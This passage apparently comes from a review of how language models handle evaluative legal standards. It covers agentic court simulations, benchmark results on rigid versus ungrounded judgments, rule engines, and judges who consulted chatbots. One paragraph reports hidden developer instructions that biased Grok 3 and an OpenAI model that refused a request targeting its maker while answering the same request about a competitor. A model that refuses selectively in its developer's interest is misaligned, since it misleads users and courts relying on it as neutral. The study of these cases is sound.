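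One commentary was inaccurate because the system gave a reason that contradicted its own facts. For the offence of facilitating prostitution, it listed official thresholds for "serious circumstances", including illegal gains of 50,000 yuan. Its first example was a guesthouse whose owners had allowed prostitution more than 100 times but had gained little more than 1,000 yuan. The system wrote that both the frequency and the gains had reached a high level, although the gains were about a fiftieth of the threshold. The court may have relied on frequency alone, or decided the case before the threshold existed, since the judgments date from 1985 to 2021, but neither possibility removes the contradiction.

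### Settled groups and new kinds of conduct

Both studies suggest that retrieval helps where courts have already spelled out what the clause means in particular kinds of cases. This is consistent with Linna and Linna, who claim only that some contexts lack reference material. When a clause has years of rulings behind it, much of the work of applying it is finding the right group of cases and noticing how the new case differs. A model with well-organised material can sometimes do this.

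It still has to weigh what it finds, as GPT-5's errors with the plain passages suggest.

Neither study tested a clause on a new kind of conduct. The 13 assembly cases were new to two of the models, but a new case can involve a familiar kind of dispute, and the guide already covers undeclared gatherings and water cannon. Luo and colleagues say their method needs enough decided cases, so it has nothing to summarise when a court faces a new problem.

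Suppose protesters flood a ministry's website with requests until it stops working, and a court has to decide whether this is an assembly and whether punishing them is necessary. A search for "blocked traffic" would probably return rulings about protesters who blocked roads, but the shared word "traffic" is no reason to accept or reject the comparison. A judge might accept it because both groups disrupted ordinary life on purpose, or reject it because the website protesters never gathered anywhere.

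Researchers could test this by removing every passage about one type of conduct, such as counter-demonstrations, from the guide and then asking older models to decide the Court's first cases of that type. They could also give a model an old edition of the guide and ask it to decide later cases that the Court has selected for the next edition. The European Court of Human Rights last updated the guide in February 2026 and has since selected a November 2026 judgment about a Swiss private hospital that dismissed staff for striking, and about union secretaries convicted of trespass over a picket on its grounds. Lawyers would have to separate the judgments that extended the law from those that only applied it. If retrieval helped only with those that applied it, Linna and Linna's claim would be right about the cases where judges have the most discretion.

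## Tests of agentic designs and of translating clauses into formal rules

A model that has found the right precedents still has to decide what they imply for the new case. Designers have tried to make this step more reliable by dividing the work among several agents, or by using a model only for questions that an ordinary program cannot answer. Linna and Linna rejected agents for general clauses because nobody can break down a term like "reasonable" into well-defined factors. To judge that objection, it helps to know where in each design the evaluation takes place.

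### Four designs

The most direct way to divide a legal question is to give each element its own agent. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, built such a system for criminal cases, called JusticeAgent. It starts from a graph of the elements the statute requires and how they depend on each other. For example, the system has to establish an injury before it can consider how serious the injury was. A coordinating agent sends each element to a separate agent, which searches the evidence and reports either a finding with its sources or that the evidence does not establish the element. A judge agent then uses the findings, the statutes and precedents, and notes on what courts have tended to do in similar circumstances to choose the charge and the sentence. It may rely only on facts in the graph.

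An agent therefore already makes a value judgment when it decides whether an injury was "serious", and the judge agent makes a larger one when it weighs the circumstances.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, a simulated courtroom in which agents play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer through the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial. The agents look up statutes and similar cases, plan a strategy, and revise it after each stage. The judge agent makes the whole evaluation after the others have argued.

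Zhang and colleagues tested SimCourt on 200 real cases, using DeepSeek-V3. Its decision on probation matched the court's in 101 cases without the simulated trial and in 146 with it. This is encouraging, because Chinese law makes probation depend partly on evaluative questions such as whether the offender has shown remorse. All the agents worked from the same file, so the trial added arguments but no new evidence. However, the defence attorney agent argues for leniency, which may just have made the judge agent more likely to grant probation. Counting wrong grants and wrong refusals separately would help show whether its judgment had improved.

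Debate between agents does not always help. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) reports that groups of agents did about as well overall as single models, though each solved some cases the other missed. In *L-MAD*, which tested whether agents could tell if one legal text follows from another, debate improved on strong single agents by up to 8 per cent. Adding agents raised accuracy, but adding rounds of discussion made results worse.

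In agentic search, a model chooses what to look up. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) had a model propose possible criminal charges, then added similar charges and ones that often occur with them. The model then received five precedents with explanations of why one charge fitted and the others did not. If it still lacked information, such as the amount of money that makes a theft "large", it searched the web and continued reasoning, so the same model did both the searching and the evaluating.

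On 1,000 Chinese cases, the model QwQ-32B named the right charge 82.5 per cent of the time by itself, 89.4 per cent with ordinary retrieval of precedents and 89.7 per cent with the full design. Almost all of the gain thus came from the precedents. Yang and colleagues did not test sentencing, the most evaluative part of the judge's work, because its "subjective nature" did not suit current models.

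In the fourth design, a language model reads the file, and a rule engine, which is a conventional program, reaches the decision. Linna and Linna sketch such a system for small consumer claims. The model extracts the parties, dates, amounts and defects, and the program applies limitation periods, notice requirements and caps on damages. Contradictory facts go to a human reviewer. None of the rules they mention is a general clause. If the statute did contain one, someone would have to judge whether the contract term was "unfair" and enter the answer before the program could apply the clause.

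### Three judgments for every case

Tu and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same cases in October 2026. Their benchmark, JusticeAxis, contains 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, of which they used 128 for evaluation. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments:

- the recorded judgment, which follows what the court decided;
- a rigid judgment, which applies the statute to the facts and ignores the circumstances;
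- an ungrounded judgment, which argues from the story on legal grounds that have no support.

Each system received the evidence as sound, images and text, with background, candidate statutes and comparable precedents. It did not receive the charge or the outcome. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three judgments its own was closest to, using the distance

$$\rho = \lambda_d D + \lambda_s\,\frac{|\log(1+s)-\log(1+s')|}{\log(1+s_{\max})}$$

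Here $D$ is 1 if the two judgments impose different types of outcome, such as prison and a suspended sentence, and 0 if they impose the same type. The lengths of the two sentences are $s$ and $s'$, and $s_{\max}$ is the longest sentence in the data. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_s$ set how much each part counts. The logarithms make the difference between one year and two matter more than the difference between 20 years and 21.

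Suppose a man stole medicine for his sick child, and a model sentences him to 12 months in prison. For illustration, let both weights be 0.5 and the longest sentence 360 months.

| Reference judgment | Outcome | Part for type | Part for length | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 6 months, suspended | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Rigid | 24 months in prison | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ungrounded | No punishment | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

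The model's judgment counts as rigid because it would have sent the man to prison, which the court did not do, although the length of the model's sentence is slightly closer to the recorded one.

A second number, the polarity score, shows which way a system tends to miss. If $R$ is the number of rigid misses and $U$ the number of ungrounded ones, then

$$\text{polarity} = \frac{R-U}{R+U}$$

A score of +1 means every miss was rigid, and −1 means every miss was ungrounded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had seven rigid misses and one ungrounded miss, so it scored $(7-1)/8 = 0.75$. The score does not measure how often a system missed, because 70 rigid misses and 10 ungrounded ones would also give 0.75.

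### Fewer invented grounds, about as much rigidity

The most useful comparison keeps the model the same and changes the design around it. Tu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, with six designs from earlier work and then with their own. The table gives their results as numbers of cases, converted from their percentages.

| System | Nearest to recorded | Nearest to rigid | Nearest to ungrounded | Polarity |
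|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Prompt to reason from statute to facts | 87 | 23 | 18 | 0.12 |
| The same form of reasoning, with retrieval | 99 | 18 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Courtroom simulation | 100 | 21 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Multimodal agents | 101 | 17 | 10 | 0.26 |
| Agentic search | 103 | 23 | 2 | 0.84 |
| One agent per element | 105 | 19 | 4 | 0.65 |
| JusticeAgent | 109 | 12 | 7 | 0.26 |
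| GPT-5.6 alone | 120 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |

Qwen alone came closest to the ungrounded judgment in 30 per cent of cases. With the borrowed designs, that share fell to between 2 and 14 per cent, a drop too large to be chance. Rigid errors barely changed, from 15 per cent for Qwen alone to between 13 and 18 per cent with the designs. This makes sense because a system that has to tie its decision to a statute and to facts in the file has less room to invent grounds, but that requirement does not help it decide how much a sick child should reduce a thief's sentence.

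JusticeAgent reduced rigid errors to 9 per cent, but that is only seven cases fewer than Qwen alone and could easily be chance. There is also little sign that the reduction came from the part of the system meant to produce it. The notes on similar circumstances record what courts have tended to do for a given country, type of offence and level of seriousness, somewhat as case groups do for a general clause. JusticeAgent derives these notes from its own earlier runs, and a separate checker tests each note's reliability. The system does not act on two failures, but it rewrites or drops a note after 17 failures in 20 uses.

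When these notes were removed, the judge agent's rigid errors rose from 12 to 14 and its ungrounded errors from 7 to 9, so the polarity score fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22. Tu and colleagues write that the agent became more rigid, as it should have if the notes had taught it to weigh circumstances, but the lower score doesn't support that claim.

GPT-5.6 came nearest the recorded judgment in 94 per cent of cases without any of these designs. It made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen did with any of them, so the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of design. The gains from each can also combine. Claude Sonnet 5 named the exact charge in 78 per cent of cases alone and in 94 per cent as part of JusticeAgent.

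### What the distances leave out

The ranking of the designs is much less certain than the fall in ungrounded errors. JusticeAgent beat the design with one agent per element by only four cases. Each result has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The distance also compares only outcomes, so a badly reasoned judgment counts as a success if its sentence is close to the court's, and a carefully argued but lenient one can count as ungrounded. The formula does not include the charge either. GPT-5.6 was nearest the recorded judgment in 120 cases but named the exact charge in only 114, so at least six of its successes involved the wrong offence.

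Part of JusticeAgent's gain may come from the audio recordings. When Tu and colleagues replaced the sound with a written description, the number of JusticeAgent's judgments closest to the one on record fell from 109 to 84, not far above the 70 for Qwen alone. They also gave written descriptions to models that cannot process sound. If Qwen was one of these, the comparison of 109 with 70 partly measures the effect of having the audio.

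GPT-5.6 also matched the court's sentence exactly in 85 per cent of cases. Two human judges sentencing independently would probably agree to the month far less often. Some of the sentences may have been mandatory, or the supplied precedents may have strongly indicated the result. Material about some of the cases may also have been in the model's training data, because courts and public agencies had released the recordings. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names, but a distinctive crime can be recognisable without them.

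The systems had an easier task than a court in one respect, because the file already contained the candidate statutes and comparable precedents. The results are also only indirect evidence about general clauses, because the tests concerned discretion over charge and sentence. A sentencing judge usually chooses a point within a range that the legislature has set, after establishing that the defendant committed an offence, whereas a judge who applies "unconscionable" decides whether the contract binds anyone, often with no range to start from. The results are still relevant, because both judges have to weigh circumstances.

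### Programs that leave the hard words to a model

A few studies have tested rule engines on evaluative terms. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, encoded a Dutch provision that lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. In their example, a director sells himself the company car and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company, which goes bankrupt months later.

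Their program handles the parts with definite answers. For example, it can calculate whether the sale took place within a year before the bankruptcy, in which case the law may presume that the director knew it would harm creditors. A language model answers the other questions with true or false after reading similar judgments from a collection of 846. One is whether the parties "ought to have known" about the harm. The Dutch Supreme Court has clarified that this depends on whether bankruptcy was foreseeable with a "reasonable" degree of probability, so the test still contains a general term.

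On ten cases, the system handled most requirements reasonably well but did poorly on the knowledge requirement. Retrieving more judgments had no clear effect. Ten cases is a very small sample. The knowledge test was also harder because the model had to give eight true-or-false answers for it, but only one for each of the other two evaluative requirements.

A larger test concerns Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred, or calls for violence, against certain groups in a manner "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, turned this provision into a tree of yes-or-no questions. A model answers the questions at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and a program combines the answers with "and" and "or".

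Mistral Large classified 868 social media posts both with the tree and with written instructions that gave the definitions and the logic. With the tree, 86 per cent of the posts it flagged were illegal according to the reference answers, compared with 49 per cent with the instructions. It also found more of the illegal posts with the tree, 89 per cent compared with 69 per cent. Forcing a model to follow the structure of a provision can therefore work better than explaining the structure to it.

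Much of this improvement may come from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes to each of three questions 30 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated. It will wrongly answer yes to all three only $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent, of the time. The same multiplication makes a cautious model miss more illegal posts. If it correctly recognises each element 80 per cent of the time, it finds all three in only $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent, of illegal posts. GPT-5 mini, the most cautious model in the test, found 14 per cent. The tree also had an advantage because the reference answers came from combining annotators' answers about separate elements in a similar way.

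The program contributes little to hard cases such as one of von Cossel's examples, in which a post calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out. The post calls for violence and targets a protected group, but von Cossel argues that it is not punishable under this provision because a majority population does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace element requires. The outcome depends on the public-peace question, which the program passes to the model, and the rest of the tree cannot correct a wrong answer.

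### "Good faith" as a box to tick

A model can also write the tree in place of experts. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees, including Article 3 of the unfair terms directive. Another model matched the parts of the trees that meant the same thing. A solver, a program that searches through combinations of true and false, then looked for cases in which two trees gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare gave different results in at least one possible case.

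A simplified encoding of Article 3(1) is

$$\text{unfair} = N \land G \land I$$

where $\land$ means "and". $N$ is true if the parties did not individually negotiate the term, $G$ if the term is contrary to good faith, and $I$ if it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.

The solver found a disagreement about $N$, and a model then turned it into a story. Maria joins a gym, and during the sign-up meeting the manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She has no chance to change it, and the manager cannot prove that they negotiated it. Let $D$ mean that the gym drafted the clause in advance, and let $B$ mean that the gym cannot prove that the clause was negotiated. Here $D$ is false and $B$ is true.

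| Model | Its encoding of "not individually negotiated" | Value of $N$ | Result for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | $D$ or $B$ | True | Unfair |
| Kimi K2.5 | $D$ and $B$ | False | Not unfair |

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with GLM-5.1. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because it treats the burden of proof as an extra condition consumers have to meet, when it is a safeguard for them. GLM's version reaches the right result, but its reasoning is odd, because the directive's sentence on the burden of proof refers to a "standard term" and the manager made this one up on the spot. The better reason for protecting Maria is that she could not influence the clause. If both trees left that reason out, comparing them could not have revealed the omission.

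This is a useful way to find mistakes in how the parts of a provision fit together, and it can also expose real legal disputes. Eight of the models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and the split matched a disagreement among commentators about an ambiguous exception.

But the method cannot find disagreements about what good faith requires. The instructions required the models to stop at facts that somebody could assess objectively, or at general legal concepts, without breaking those concepts down in detail. "Good faith" is such a concept, and when it is a single box in two trees, the solver gives both boxes the same value. Two lawyers could disagree completely about whether the €500 limit breaches good faith, and their trees would still be identical.

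An encoder can go further and define "significant imbalance", for example by treating any limit on liability below €1,000 as one. But this replaces the standard with a rule, and a gym could satisfy the rule by raising its limit to €1,000, even if a typical injury costs 50 times as much.

True-or-false conditions also fail to capture matters of degree. California courts, for example, accept weaker evidence that a contract's terms were unfair when the bargaining was especially unfair, and vice versa. Two true-or-false conditions joined by "and" cannot express this trade-off, because each must meet its own threshold. A program could use scores, but it would need weights that the law does not specify.

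Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision. For Article 3, this left out the requirement in Article 4(1) to consider all the circumstances. A fuller encoding could add that requirement as another condition, but the program still could not determine which circumstances mattered.

### Checking the form of an argument

Heydari and Leowald propose that a program should check the structure of a legal argument, since they accept that it cannot settle evaluative questions. A language model would write the analysis in a formal language, and a small separate program would accept or reject it. For calculations such as deadlines, acceptance would guarantee that the result followed from the encoded rules. For open-textured terms, it would guarantee only that the analysis had addressed every required step in the right order and without logical errors.

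Their example is the American constitutional test for whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". For each factor, the model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The program rejects the analysis if a factor is missing or if two entries are inconsistent. The model decides whether growing marijuana for personal use is economic, and the program does not check whether that answer is right.

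The same form could cover Article 3(1). One model might enter that the gym's clause is contrary to good faith because Maria could not change it. Another might enter that the clause is not contrary to good faith, since the manager read it aloud and she could have joined a different gym. Both analyses would pass, despite their opposite results. The form would still help a judge reviewing a draft, who could see at once that the dispute was about good faith and read the reason given.

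Someone must also decide what the structure is before a program can check it. Heydari and Leowald's program does not let the remaining factors outweigh a finding that the activity is not economic. That may be a good reading of the cases, but it is a decision about how much one factor counts, and the program would enforce it every time. The program also could not detect that an opinion had missed a decisive factor that was not named in an open-ended list.

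Heydari and Leowald also want to use the program to train models, by rewarding analyses that pass. This should work well for deadlines, where the analyses that pass are nearly always the correct ones. For good faith, the two opposite analyses of the gym's clause would earn the same reward, so the training would teach a model to complete the form properly but not which answer was better. They acknowledge that their design does not guarantee evaluative premises and that they have not yet tested it against other systems.

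### What remains of the objection to agents

Linna and Linna were right that designers cannot reduce an evaluative term to well-defined factors and leave the rest to logic, and none of these systems does so. SimCourt gives the whole decision to a judge agent, and GLARE does not cover sentencing. The rule engines pass questions about "ought to have known" and "public peace" to a model. JusticeAgent divides the case into the smallest parts, but one agent still weighs everything at the end.

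The evidence suggests that agents can still help. Besides weighing the considerations badly, a judge applying a general clause can overlook a requirement or rely on a ground with no legal basis. The designs in JusticeAxis greatly reduced the last of these errors in criminal cases, and there is no obvious reason why the benefit should disappear when the question is whether a gym acted in good faith. SimCourt's results on probation suggest that hearing both sides may improve the weighing too, although a shift towards leniency could also explain them.

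Dividing up a case has not been shown to make a model better at weighing it. Rigid errors are the closest measure of that ability here, and the borrowed designs left them almost unchanged. A direct test would use disputes about unfair terms. For each dispute, lawyers could write two judgments to compare with the court's own, one that mechanically applies the directive's list of suspect terms and one that favours the consumer out of sympathy alone. The single model should also get as much computing time as the agents. Otherwise, agents that read the file 20 times might do better only because the single model read it once.

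## How courts use models, and whether the discretion can be passed on

Some judges have asked chatbots questions while deciding real cases, and a few have described this in their opinions. Most of those questions were about facts or the meaning of words, so the cases are only indirect evidence about general clauses.

### Judges who consulted a chatbot

The best-known example is Kevin Newsom's opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). According to the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*, Newsom checked three dictionaries and found three different answers before asking ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline was "landscaping". He got a qualified yes. The question did not determine the outcome, and he described models as "one tool among many". Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked models whether robbers who threaten people at gunpoint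 have "physically restrained" them, a finding that would lengthen the sentence.

A third case, *Ross v. United States* (2025) in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, came closer to an evaluative standard. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes when it was 98°F (37°C) outside, with all four windows lowered three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog well before Ross came back. The trial judge convicted her under a statute that punishes anyone who "unnecessarily fails to provide" an animal with proper protection from the weather.

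"Unnecessarily" and "proper" are evaluative words, but the appeal depended on a question of fact. The prosecution had not proved how hot the car was. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" when he arrived, but also that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". The prosecution argued that everybody knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. The court held, by two votes to one, that common knowledge could not replace the missing evidence, and ordered an acquittal.

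Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, thought the evidence was sufficient without help from a chatbot, but he tested his idea of common knowledge by asking ChatGPT about Cinnamon and then about *Jordan*. In that 1970 case, the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd out in the cold. The majority replied with a question based on *Long*, in which the court had found too little evidence that a stolen ten-year-old car was worth $1,000.

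| Question to ChatGPT | Asked by | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F with the windows slightly open? | Deahl | Yes, very |
| Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | Deahl | It depends on several factors |
| What would a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid have been worth in 2012? | Majority | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
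| Was such a car worth more than $1,000, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Deahl | Probably, but whether beyond a reasonable doubt depends on mileage, condition and so on |
| Was harm to the dog in the car very likely, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Deahl | Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt |

The majority used the third answer to show that ChatGPT's confidence did not match the court's own precedents. Deahl removed the mismatch by adding the standard of proof to the question. In April 2025 the University of Melbourne put Deahl's questions to newer models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude both answered that the hot car was dangerous to the dog. ChatGPT-4o also answered, in agreement with Deahl, that this was beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a conviction, while Claude answered that the standard was not met.

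The University of Melbourne's article overstates Deahl's confidence that a court can use a model to learn what ordinary people know. He wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it also identified the forty-first element as niobium. He argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the majority's objection. The majority accepted that some dogs would suffer in a hot car but wanted evidence about the particular dog and car in the case.

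Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of both colleagues' experiments because they involved "no delegation of decision-making". He was more worried about confidentiality. For example, a judge who uploads the briefs before the court announces the panel could reveal who is hearing the case. A draft opinion could also leak to other users if the AI company trains its model on it.

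### Arbitration and courts abroad

Private arbitration may give AI a larger role than courts do, because the parties can agree to its use. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At first it took only construction disputes that the parties were willing to argue entirely on paper, and a human arbitrator had to review the draft award before issuing it. Such cases avoid the problem of judging whether a witness is honest, but they can still raise evaluative questions, such as whether a delay was reasonable. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said AI might catch on through such platforms, which promise much cheaper and faster decisions, before it does in courts.

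Consent is a good justification when two construction companies choose the procedure, but a weaker one when a gym puts it in its standard terms. Compulsory arbitration was one of the eight types of suspect clause that the CLAUDETTE researchers looked for, so a court might first have to decide whether the clause sending customers to the AI arbitrator was fair.

China has gone furthest in using language models in public courts. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court as the first to use them in judicial decisions on a large scale. Its system covers 85 steps of the process and nearly all civil and commercial cases. According to the University of Melbourne, Chinese systems of this kind suggest questions for the judge to ask, then write the reasons for the decision based on the judge's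 yes-or-no answers on the disputed issues.

Under this arrangement, the judge decides whether a fee is unfair and the model writes the reasons. That may be harmless where the law is settled. Under a general clause it removes a useful check, because judges sometimes discover only while writing that they cannot justify the result they had in mind. They will not discover this by reading the output of a model that can write a fluent opinion for either answer.

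The reported uses elsewhere are more piecemeal. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the summary in a judgment. Brazil uses AI tools to reduce its court backlog, and one judge there issued a decision drafted with ChatGPT that cited an invented precedent.

### Rulings against judges in 2026

Invented precedents have since led to formal criticism of judges. Broughton's *South Africa* (2026) reports on an appeal in Johannesburg between separated parents who disagreed about where their children should go to school. Acting Judge Themba Khaba's judgment contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. Three appeal judges upheld his result, but one of them, Ingrid Opperman, wrote in a separate ruling that the errors were consistent with AI "hallucinations" and referred Khaba to the Legal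 Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) adds that she wanted the judiciary to control how courts develop, buy and use AI.

South African courts decide disputes about children by asking what is in the child's best interests, one of the most open standards in law. Khaba's judgment reached the right answer under that standard, but Opperman plainly thought that the parents were also entitled to real reasons. By contrast, a Georgia appeal court threw out a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

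A third rebuke has a much weaker basis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces a footnote that Judge Edith Jones of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit added to an election-law ruling in February 2026. She noted that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a Texas election case, but conceded that it was "uncertain" whether he meant the case before her. She warned that the public must not think that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". LegalTech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) replied that the interview showed him using AI responsibly.

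These reports are a poor guide to how judges use models. The public learns about a case when a judge chooses to disclose the use or when somebody checks a citation and finds that the model invented it. A judge who asked a chatbot whether a contract term was unfair, liked the answer and supported it with real precedents would leave no trace. Posner cited surveys in which most federal judges reported using AI in some capacity, and he expects them to rely on it more and more without always saying so. Even when the use is known, nobody knows whether the judge would have ruled differently without the model.

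### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk, but does not ban it, if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, so an AI arbitrator in Europe would probably be included. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

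These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply to this category of system from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

The Act treats a model that helps a judge calculate a deadline from the facts much like one that helps decide what a general clause such as good faith requires, although the judge has far more discretion to lose in the second case. The classification depends mainly on the purpose for which a company supplies its system. The Act clearly covers a product built for courts, but it is less clear what it would require when a judge uses an ordinary chatbot, as Newsom did.

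Courts' own rules can be stricter. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision contained references to fake cases, and the province's courts responded with joint guidelines. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, a lawyer's newsletter, sets out what they permit:

- Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information within specified sources.
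- They may not use it for legal reasoning, for analysing facts or evidence, for determining the outcome, or for drafting reasons.

These guidelines would have barred Newsom from asking a model about landscaping and Deahl from asking one about the dog. They would also forbid the Shenzhen method of generating reasons from yes-or-no answers. The guidelines are fairly easy to follow because they permit or forbid uses by task, but they rule out some uses that Howard considered good examples of a judge thinking harder about a case.

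### Correlations and reasons

Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues on philosophical grounds that models should not be judges, even if they never make a mistake. He imagines two beings that can predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written. One is a Martian that tracks every particle in a universe governed by physical laws. The other is a "syntax monster" that uses patterns of words in earlier texts and in the parties' filings. People then appoint them as judges.

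Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster can only answer that certain patterns of characters appeared with a certain regularity in certain texts. That may accurately explain where the order came from, but Tom wanted to know what justified it. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying she had not had lunch would make the same mistake. The monster could produce an economist's forecast without any loss, because the economist also works from causes and correlations. Afrouzi thinks judgments are different because, in any legal system worth having, judges must reach the right outcome on the right kind of grounds. He argues that an AI judge, like the monster, has only correlations.

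Tom already has a partial answer, though, because if the monster has reproduced the human judgment word for word, his document contains the human judge's reasons. Afrouzi's objection must be that those reasons did not lead the monster to its order. How much this matters depends on what a judgment is for. If it is a public justification that the parties can test and an appeal court can correct, the document might serve that purpose wherever it came from. But if a judgment is also one person's account of how they used their power over another, the document is a kind of forgery, because it gives reasons that did not produce the order.

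The step from the monster to real systems is also open to doubt, because Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only correlate, and this would have to be shown for an actual model. If a model's ruling on a contract changes with the size of the print but not with the buyer's name, the fine print seems to work as a reason in at least some sense. Afrouzi could reply that this is just a more elaborate correlation. But then no behaviour could count against his view, and the disagreement would be about what it means to have a reason.

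Another reply is that human judges don't always meet the standard either, as the unstated sympathy in the war crimes experiment suggests. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a study from Kenya, quotes an official who defended opaque sentencing software in Wisconsin by saying that the judge's mind is "a black box, too". Afrouzi claims only that a judge's reasons must attempt to justify the decision, not that they always succeed. But the reasons models write also look like attempts at justification, so he still needs to show that they are not the model's real grounds.

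American juries weaken the argument that every decision needs reasons. They regularly decide whether somebody took reasonable care, and they usually announce a verdict without explaining it. However, a jury has authority partly because its members are citizens drawn from the community whose standards they apply. A model has no such standing, even if it predicts their verdict perfectly, so the example also makes the question of who decides more important.

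### Whose choice it is

Some legal scholars regard AI and the judicial role as structurally incompatible. They argue that when the usual methods of interpretation leave several outcomes open, the law entrusts the choice to the judge hearing the case, who must reflect and decide personally. Copying another judge's decision would not count as exercising discretion, even if the earlier case were identical. They add that a system trained on past decisions tends to treat the differences between judges as noise, so it learns the common pattern without learning to choose.

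The claim about noise is a prediction about models, and some evidence fits it, such as the models' near-unanimous answer that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. The rest is a claim about the law, and legislatures could change who makes the choice, as the parties to an arbitration already do. So the incompatibility is with the judge's office as it now exists, and better models would not remove it. Supporters of this view largely accept that, but think changing who makes the choice would mean rethinking what courts are for in a democracy.

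Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that when a judge leaves a choice to a model, the discretion passes to the company that built it. Developers shape a model's answers after its initial training, often with examples from a small and unrepresentative group of people. They can also add hidden instructions. Users discovered that xAI had told its Grok 3 model to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. When Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it answered the same kind of question about Anthropic, a competitor.

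Curl and colleagues' argument is about ordinary meaning, but it seems stronger for general clauses. A judge can catch a strange answer about the word "landscaping" by checking a dictionary or a survey. It is much harder to prove that a model is slightly too lenient towards limits on liability, because reasonable judges differ about those anyway. Suppose a customer challenges a chatbot company's own terms of service as unfair, and the judge consults that company's chatbot. Even if nobody has tampered with the chatbot, the customer has no good way to confirm that.

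A court could reduce this risk by running an open model on its own computers and keeping the version fixed. The company then could not change the answers during a case, and the parties' experts could test the model. But somebody outside the court would still have shaped the model's answers about what is fair.

The usual reply is that advising a judge differs from deciding a case. Judges already let clerks research the law and draft opinions, and nobody thinks the clerks are deciding the cases. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* quotes Eugene Volokh, a law professor, who considers it legitimate for AI to draft opinions that judges then review. Curl and colleagues respond that judges choose and supervise their clerks, while a company controls a commercial model and can change it at any time. They also think judges will defer to a model more than to a dictionary, since a model can generate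 an answer to the exact question in the case.

The distinction between advice and decision is sound in principle, but how much it protects depends on how the judge uses the advice. A judge who forms a view of whether a fee is unfair and then asks a model for the best arguments against that view is clearly still making the decision, but one who receives a finished draft at the end of a day with forty cases may do no more than sign it. Disclosure would help in both situations because the losing party could then argue about how the judge used the model.

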